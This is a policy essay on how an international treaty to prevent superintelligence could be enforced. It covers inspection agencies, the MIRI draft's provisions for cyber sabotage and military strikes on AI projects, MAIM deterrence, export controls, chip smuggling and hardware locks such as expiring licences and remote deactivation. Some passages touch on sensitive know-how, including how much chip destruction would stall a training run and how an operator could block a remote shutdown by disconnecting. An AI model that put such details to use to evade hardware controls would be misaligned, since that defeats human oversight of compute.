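In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence (Klein and Patrick, 2024). According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, policymakers have since looked to nuclear control more than to any other model. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, also draw on infectious disease control. Üzümcü ran the OPCW while it removed Syria's chemical weapons, so he has more practical experience of this arrangement than most of its advocates.

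Some proposals leave nearly all enforcement to national regulators. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that countries license their own developers while an International AI Agency monitors the regulators and a separate agreement restricts the spread of advanced chips. The agency would be fairly small because it would not have to supervise every company. If a regulator overlooked a breach by a national champion, the agency could report it, and other governments would have to decide whether to withhold chips. A regulator that answers to the ministers who fund a developer's project might hide a breach by underreporting the size of a training run, so the agency would need raw records as well as the regulator's summary.

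*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes audits developers above a compute threshold. The institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. This combines determination and authorisation in one body and saves the months that a referral takes. Execution still depends on the host country, whose law has to make the order binding and whose police have to enforce it. If the host does nothing, the training continues, although the developer's customers and chip suppliers would at least know it was illegal.

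Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from five security agreements and conclude that verification is essential. Their strongest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret bioweapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until defectors exposed it. They do not settle which enforcement tasks an AI body should carry out alone, which it should refer to the Security Council and which it should leave to its members. The record of the IAEA and the OPCW suggests a partial answer, which is that anything that has to happen within weeks should not depend on a referral to the Council.

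Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the most detailed recent work on inspectors. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often. These figures show what negotiators chose, but provide little evidence about which choice caught more violators.

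Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this to propose a new agency with three layers. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to major sites routinely or when something looked wrong. An unusual pattern of computing would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful friend. States are probably also deterred by the fear of finding nothing or revealing an intelligence source. An automatic trigger would help with all three problems.

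The trigger would not help if a government refused to admit inspectors. The Uppsala design ends with the inspection and leaves the response entirely to states. If they did nothing, the training run would continue even though the agency had documented it accurately. The trigger could also cover refusals. If a state kept inspectors out for more than a day, the treaty could treat this as a breach and require members to suspend chip deliveries until the site opened.

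Staffing would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, at industry rates would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, compared with $8 million to $13 million at current inspector rates.

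### National intelligence or a neutral agency?

Under the MIRI draft, states would do much of the detection as well as the enforcement. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find the world's AI chips using sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections. They chose this approach because the United States and China would not trust an agency to check the other. Past cases offer some support for it, since an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

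Other governments may not believe what an intelligence service tells them, particularly after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. Article III of the draft agreement accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* creates an International Superintelligence Agency, whose executive council reports compliance problems to a conference of all members. A conference of that size could give a finding wide support, but it would be far too slow to judge a training run that takes 29 days.

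Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to fail fairly soon if states don't enforce it. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more optimistic about restraint between the two powers. In Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes constraints that the two countries can verify, report and submit to independent audit. Verification, reporting and audits are all ways to detect a breach. The natural penalty for a breach is that the other side stops restraining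 itself, which needs no vote. Doing so also restarts the race, so a government that discovered a minor violation might prefer to ignore it. The agreement therefore needs smaller penalties, such as a temporary suspension of chip sales, that a government can apply without abandoning it altogether.

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows the risk of relying on two parties to inspect each other. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries promised to respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check as well as before, and there was no agency to continue inspections during the dispute.

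States have to negotiate how much inspection to allow. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that they failed to agree and left underground tests out of the treaty. For AI, the article considers a more modest agreement in which each country would declare its large training runs and let the other monitor them. It would set no caps, so there would be less to enforce. Each government would get a warning and decide how to respond. But every improvement in monitoring may also reveal more of the other country's secrets, and a government confident of winning the race would have little reason to accept such an agreement.

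### Using access to markets

Countries can refuse American or Chinese AI products even if they cannot inspect the laboratories that make them. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join the EU in requiring testing before release and independent audits as conditions of access to their markets. Each government could apply these conditions under its own law, without asking the Security Council.

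Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that Regroup Playbook recommends as a model, sets standards and audits governments but cannot ground an airline. Its members can refuse airlines from a country whose safety oversight is inadequate. In May 2021 the United States found that Mexico's oversight did not meet the international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes. Mexico strengthened its aviation authority and regained its safety rating in September 2023. Mexico had a strong commercial reason to comply, which a ministry secretly training an AI model for its own use would not have.

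## Permitting states to use force or sabotage themselves

The threat of losing customers won't deter a ministry that trains a forbidden model for its own use. If the ministry also keeps inspectors out, another government that feels threatened may attack the project without waiting for permission. Most arms control agreements do not mention this possibility, but the MIRI draft permits such attacks and tries to regulate them in advance.

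### What Article XII allows

Any member state may take a protective action on its own under Article XII. Its nine paragraphs work as follows:

1. The members agree that superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all, and that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require action before it exists.
2. A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence in breach of the main rules or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the member first tries other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
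3. It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, disable particular facilities or destroy AI hardware by military force.
4. It limits harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
5. It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims.
6. It publishes a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that gives its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
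7. It stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the violator has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed.
8. Other members do not retaliate, impose sanctions or treat the action as aggression.
9. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

A state that has left the agreement can still be a target. Scher and colleagues put these provisions in writing because they consider the threat of force "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and because written rules might limit its misuse.

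The limits restrict states less than they appear to. Sanctions take months, but a secret run on 1,000 H100 chips takes about 29 days. Almost any secret run would therefore count as time-sensitive, and the last-resort rule would seldom apply. The state that wants to attack also judges whether its own evidence is credible. The fourth paragraph is weaker than the existing law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

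An attacker would also have to show that the project was aimed at superintelligence, and any developer could claim to be working on something else, such as medicines. The companion treaty from If Anyone Builds It makes this much easier to prove by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. But this presumption could also permit a state to bomb a company for training a model weaker than many already on sale.

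The duty not to retaliate is the most ambitious part. It binds only members, so an outside state could retaliate immediately. Even a member could claim that the attack on its territory was disproportionate and retaliate before the Council met.

The companion version's majority vote on whether an attack was justified is better than the MIRI draft's consensus rule, although the vote may come after the building has been destroyed. Neither version mentions compensation for an unjustified attack, which a treaty should include. At the draft's prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion, and a government that might have to replace them would check its evidence more carefully.

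### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack will exist with or without a treaty. In 2025 they argued that every great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

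Under MAIM, a government that sees a rival's project becoming dangerous starts with covert sabotage. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

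The most thorough criticism comes from MIRI, the institute that later produced Article XII. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the red line comes too late and is too hard to see. Companies hand research over to AI systems gradually, so there may be no clear moment at which to act. Foreign governments would need inspections to follow the process, and under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure those inspections. But that threat is not very credible if nobody can yet detect what would trigger it.

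MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found that the threat of attack gives a government little reason to stop its project. The government loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, but carrying on at least gives it a chance of winning first.

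Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think an imprecise red line can deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is. In response to Rehman, they argue that sabotage is useful even against a government determined to race, because it reveals that government's intentions and makes it spend money on protection.

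The last reply is the weakest, because companies also need protection from criminals and terrorists, and a foreign spy could not easily tell ordinary security from preparation for a race. Better security also makes the mild options less effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would also require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. A government losing either ability might attack while it still could.

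Other critics question the premise. Wildeford examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a few months into an insurmountable lead. Nobody can settle this yet, but governments will act on their beliefs about it.

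Two proposals from RAND would reduce the reasons to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem resilient, modeled on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their proposal conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects stay vulnerable.

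MIRI proposed keeping the threat but moving the red line much earlier, to chip manufacturing or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see. The draft agreement did this seven months later. Article XII is therefore close to MAIM, except that its trigger comes earlier and it is part of a treaty.

### Whether fear of war would be enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman hope that fear of conflict could enforce a treaty. They base this hope on modeling the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

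Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoffs are:

- holding back: 10*p*
- racing: 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* exceeds one in nine. A government that was only 12% confident that its rival would hold back would therefore still hold back itself. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

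The result depends heavily on the value of 2 that Katzke and Futerman assign to winning the race alone. If a government valued that at 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident. If it valued it above 10, it would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control over its AI or the collapse of its own democracy. A leader who doubts those dangers would set it higher.

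Their argument also relies on the threat of force. They expect that a rival might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Fear of such an attack would enforce the treaty. The threat is much the same as in Article XII, except that the attacker would have no duty to explain the attack or limit its aims.

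### Does Article 51 cover it?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, the attack must have begun. Several governments, including the American and British ones, also accept anticipatory self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

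Preventive self-defence extends to dangers that may emerge later, and few governments accept it. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take the matter to the Security Council. The following year the International Court of Justice held, in a case about Uganda's invasion of Congo, that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits.

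Article XII refers to pre-emptive action, but most of what it permits is preventive, since a state that trains a large model may have no intention of attacking anyone. The best argument for the draft is that nobody could defend themselves once a hostile superintelligence existed, so force should count as necessary at the last chance to prevent one. That might justify an attack on a project very close to success, but it does not fit the draft's deliberately low limits. Those limits leave states time to act, so a state enforcing them cannot easily claim that it is at its last chance.

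Governments have had mixed reactions to past strikes on nuclear sites. In June 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, and the United States voted in favour. In June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while BRICS, which includes China, Russia and India, condemned the strikes as illegal. Western governments have become more tolerant of such strikes, but governments are still far from agreeing that they are acceptable.

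A treaty could strengthen the legal case for force or sabotage only against its own members. By joining, a state might consent in advance to action on its territory. It would probably try to withdraw that consent if an attack were imminent, and lawyers disagree about whether it could legally do so. A state outside the treaty has given no such consent, and members cannot make an attack on it lawful by agreeing among themselves, because under Article 103 the UN Charter overrides other treaties.

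Mild cyber sabotage has a better legal basis. A state injured by a breach may take countermeasures, which means it may break some of its own obligations to the violator to make the violator comply, as long as it does not use force. Temporarily locking a developer out of its cluster might qualify, but destroying the chips would not.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimated effect | What the target government did next |
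|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | An unfinished reactor | Disputed | Built a secret enrichment programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Syria never rebuilt it | Cleared the site and denied it was a reactor |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges | From almost no delay to two years | Replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| Iran, June 2025 | Fordow, Natanz, Isfahan and other sites | From a few months to several years | Stopped cooperating with inspectors |

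Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, though French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made this hard to hide. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, found that the weapons effort had lacked direction before the raid and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a serious secret programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, later said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000. It did grow, but his figures may be too high because he exaggerated other claims about Iraqi weapons.

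Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and still had none ten years later. Both sides may be right, since the raid probably made Iraq more determined but pushed it towards a slower method. The raid also drove the work out of the inspectors' sight, and Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the programme until the Gulf War exposed it. Without that war, which began for other reasons, Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years.

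The attack on Syria's reactor was the clearest success. North Korea had helped build the reactor, and Syria could not easily replace it. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years, which allowed President Assad to avoid admitting the loss, and he did not retaliate. The public statement that Article XII requires would make this kind of restraint harder, but the draft allows a delay for security reasons, and a treaty could also allow one to prevent retaliation.

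Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made Iranian centrifuges spin at speeds that broke them. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran back 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, found from IAEA figures that Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing during the attack. Her evidence is stronger, because it rests on inspectors' measurements and the officials had reason to judge their own operation favorably.

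In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and nine days later American bombers struck Iran's most heavily protected enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow. The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, according to a leaked early American intelligence assessment. The Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years, and the CIA's director said several key facilities would take years to rebuild. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged that the strikes had effectively destroyed the enrichment programme, but warned that Iran still had uranium and centrifuges it could use.

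These estimates differ partly because some cover getting a few centrifuges running, which takes months, and others cover rebuilding an industry, which takes years. The IAEA also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

An attack seems to achieve most when the target is a single facility that the government cannot replace, such as a weak state's only data centre, filled with imported chips. An attack on one data centre in the United States or China would probably achieve less, because those countries have others and many people who know how to use them.

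Partial damage would also achieve little. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100 chips about 145 days. If saboteurs destroyed 11% of the chips at the start, the same share of centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, the rest would finish the run in 163 days. To stretch the run to three years, they would have to destroy about 87% of the chips and keep the operator from replacing them.

### The data centres attacked in 2026

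Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says this may be the first time anyone has targeted such facilities in a war. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive. The damage disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and business software. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

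Iran attacked for reasons other than halting a training run. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains the attacks as an attempt to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks Iran also tried and failed to create doubts about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure.

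The attacks confirm that drones can reach large commercial data centres, as Hendrycks and Khoja assumed. They are poor evidence that such attacks can stop AI development, because moderate damage would leave much of a training cluster working. They also show that such attacks harm civilians. A treaty could reduce this harm by separating AI chips from other computers, which the treaty from If Anyone Builds It already calls on its members to try to do. Hospitals and banks that rely on AI services would still be at risk, since those services run on the same chips.

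The Revolutionary Guards claimed that the data centres they targeted supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Researchers at Just Security, quoted by Georgia Tech, answered that the United States would need special authorisation to keep military data there, and they knew of none. Outsiders could not inspect the sites to settle the matter. They would have the same difficulty after a protective action, unless inspectors had already visited the site or could reach it before anyone removed the wreckage.

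An attack on a data centre can also spread a war. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) cites the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who expects states to strike distant data centres that control an enemy's drones, which could turn a local conflict into a regional one. A company that rents computing abroad for a forbidden run would create a similar problem, because the attacker would have to bomb a country whose government might not know about the run.

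### Mistakes, pretexts, escalation and unequal treatment

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which the United States said was linked to nerve gas. The main American evidence was a soil sample. The factory made medicines, and nobody has shown that it made anything else. Mistakes about AI would be at least as easy to make, since a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a government could fire missiles at the wrong data centre because a rival had started hiding its projects.

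A treaty makes such mistakes less likely by changing what the attacker has to prove. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100 chips is already a breach, and spies can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing. The technical body could also check the evidence before an attack on a third country, but this would not work if the target were the United States or China, because both would see whatever the body received.

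A government might also use AI as an excuse for a war it wants for other reasons. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for protective actions. The military analyst William Arkin counted only 13 facilities for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles among about 100 targets. Many of the others belonged to Iraq's air defences, security services and military command. Article XII would forbid a campaign like this if its real purpose was to weaken the government, and the published list of targets would help others recognise that purpose. But the article would also give the attacker a legal argument it now lacks, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how far a determined government can stretch a legal argument, so the majority vote in the companion treaty is the better safeguard.

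Escalation is the hardest objection to answer. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. China is now much stronger and has hundreds of warheads. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. It adds that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other was plainly close to a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their sovereignty, even though an AI project would have to meet demanding technical conditions before it could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

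A Chinese or American strike on the other's leading AI project would start a war between two nuclear powers, and the victim might not believe that the attacks would stop at data centres. Supporters of protective action can point out that nuclear powers have tolerated serious conventional attacks. Russia, for example, did not respond with a nuclear weapon when Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia and could not have disarmed it. Scher and colleagues mention the safer possibility of putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement, though neither power is likely to agree to this soon.

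In practice, then, states could use Article XII's military measures only against weaker countries. Those countries would notice that the rule formally applies equally to all states, but that nobody could bomb the two strongest if they broke it. They saw similar inequality when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel had not and, most experts believe, already had nuclear weapons.

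The draft responds that the United States and China would also stop training large models and accept inspectors at their own sites. Other governments might tolerate unequal punishment if they could see the two powers complying. But the draft requires the technical body to give its full information only to Washington and Beijing. Smaller members should insist on seeing the inspection results from American and Chinese sites before they agree not to retaliate against an attack on their own sites.

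## Enforcing through chips and supply chains

Refusing to sell a country chips is far less likely to start a war than bombing its data centres. It also needs no troops, since companies and customs officers already in place would carry it out. Governments that promised in advance to cut off any violator would have something close to a standing force, although most effects of a cutoff would take months or years to appear.

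### Few suppliers, in friendly countries

Unusually few companies supply AI chips and the technology needed to make them, as If Anyone Builds It describes in the notes to its draft treaty. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips need. They print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy.

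A new chip needs all of these, so one well-placed government can hold up the supply. The Netherlands could stop deliveries of EUV machines, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its decision. But nearly all the important suppliers are in the United States or in places that rely on it for their defence, so China would probably see a cut-off as American pressure presented as treaty enforcement. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on rare earths, which many high-tech industries need, and within weeks China and the United States had agreed to suspend some of their controls on each other.

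A cut-off does little at first to a data centre that already has its chips. Chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so the violator would eventually fall behind, but a chip factory can keep producing for much longer. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It therefore restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, in case a state joins, builds factories and then leaves. Members could sell chips and equipment only to other members, which would give outsiders a good reason to join.

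### American and allied controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who needs an export licence. By autumn 2026, sellers needed one for about 40 countries and for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and Japan restricts some chipmaking equipment too. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

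A Chinese company could avoid these rules by renting chips in another country, such as Malaysia. A new BIS rule closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that gives a company from China, or another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. This limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad, and data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters now need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too.

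This threshold would be too high for the MIRI draft. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, or 16 on the faster assumptions, so a company could obey the American rule and still complete a training run that the draft forbids. The rule also doesn't limit what American companies train at home, so a treaty would need controls that apply to the exporter too.

Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that by early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

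- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then impose American controls on the allies' companies.

An earlier version of the Match Act banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version requires the company to get American permission instead. The change matters for enforcement because withdrawing maintenance is one of the few supply sanctions that affect equipment a country already owns.

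### Smuggling and what it does to a treaty

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per H100, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips.

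Leaks on this scale are tolerable if the aim is to slow a rival's industry, because a country that has to smuggle chips gets fewer of them and pays more, but they are much more serious for a treaty. Even at the lowest estimate, the smuggled chips would be enough for ten sites of 1,000 chips, each of which could exceed the draft's limit in a month. Export controls can make a large secret project difficult, but enforcers would still have to search for small ones.

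Enforcement also depends on politics. S&P Global (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that by July 2026 BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. The trade truce with China began at about the same time and may explain the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore. A treaty should require its members to publish how many suspected diversions they investigate, so that the others can see when a member stops enforcing the rules.

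### Controls inside the chip

Export controls end at the border, so researchers have proposed building some of the enforcement into the hardware. A location check is the simplest version:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than light travels in half the reply time. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look further away.

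The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act were "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

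Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reads data from each server and sends it to the company. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. The software can only read data, so it cannot stop a chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that a chip's location does not show who is using it.

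The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism, which could be a periodic audit instead of location checks. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company could move its chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman is a blogger with no legal experience, but she is right that audits need to be unannounced.

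An expiring licence goes further, because the chip stops working unless its owner renews the licence. The chip counts its operations and shuts down when it reaches the number the licence allows. The owner then needs a new licence, whose digital signature the chip can check without an internet connection.

Suppose each chip's licence allows 10²⁰ operations, almost three days' work for an H100. A site with 1,000 chips would need ten licences per chip to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give inspectors nine chances to refuse a renewal. A site with 10,000 chips would reach that total on its first licence. Larger sites would therefore need smaller allowances, perhaps 10¹⁹ operations, which would run out every seven hours. Data centres that serve hospitals or banks would not want to depend on such frequent renewals.

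Counting operations also does not show what a chip is doing, since a chip that answers customers' questions may be as busy as one that trains a model. Inspectors could distinguish the two by monitoring the workload. They would compare the operator's description of a job with readings of power, memory and traffic between chips, and might rerun part of it on their own machines. In 2022, MIT researchers published readings from thousands of jobs on their supercomputer and challenged others to identify the type of neural network behind each one. The data were a useful start, but they came from jobs that nobody was trying to disguise.

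Article VII of the MIRI draft also provides for chips that the Executive Council can deactivate remotely. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to work inside data centres at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant controls that would permit more use of the chips with fewer inspections. However, an operator can block a remote command by disconnecting the network before it arrives. The chip would therefore have to shut down when it stopped receiving signals from the Council, which amounts to an expiring licence.

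| Control | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Limit where a chip could be | In use, but not on every chip |
| Expiring licence | Stop a chip that nobody has renewed | Proposal for AI chips; Intel has sold server processors with features that need a licence |
| Fixed set | Let a chip connect at high speed only to a few named others | Proposal |
| Workload monitoring | Distinguish training from other uses | Research prototypes |
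| Remote deactivation | Shut down a chip on command | Proposal in the MIRI draft |

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues combine most of these controls in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training. They acknowledge that the mechanisms that change the hardware are not ready to use.

Even once the locks are ready, the chips that companies have already bought will lack them. Fleet Intelligence, for instance, works on the H100's generation but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newer generations. Inspectors and cameras would have to watch the older chips until they wore out. Chips made in China would have no American locks, so Chinese manufacturers would have to add their own, and the United States and China would each want to examine the other's designs.

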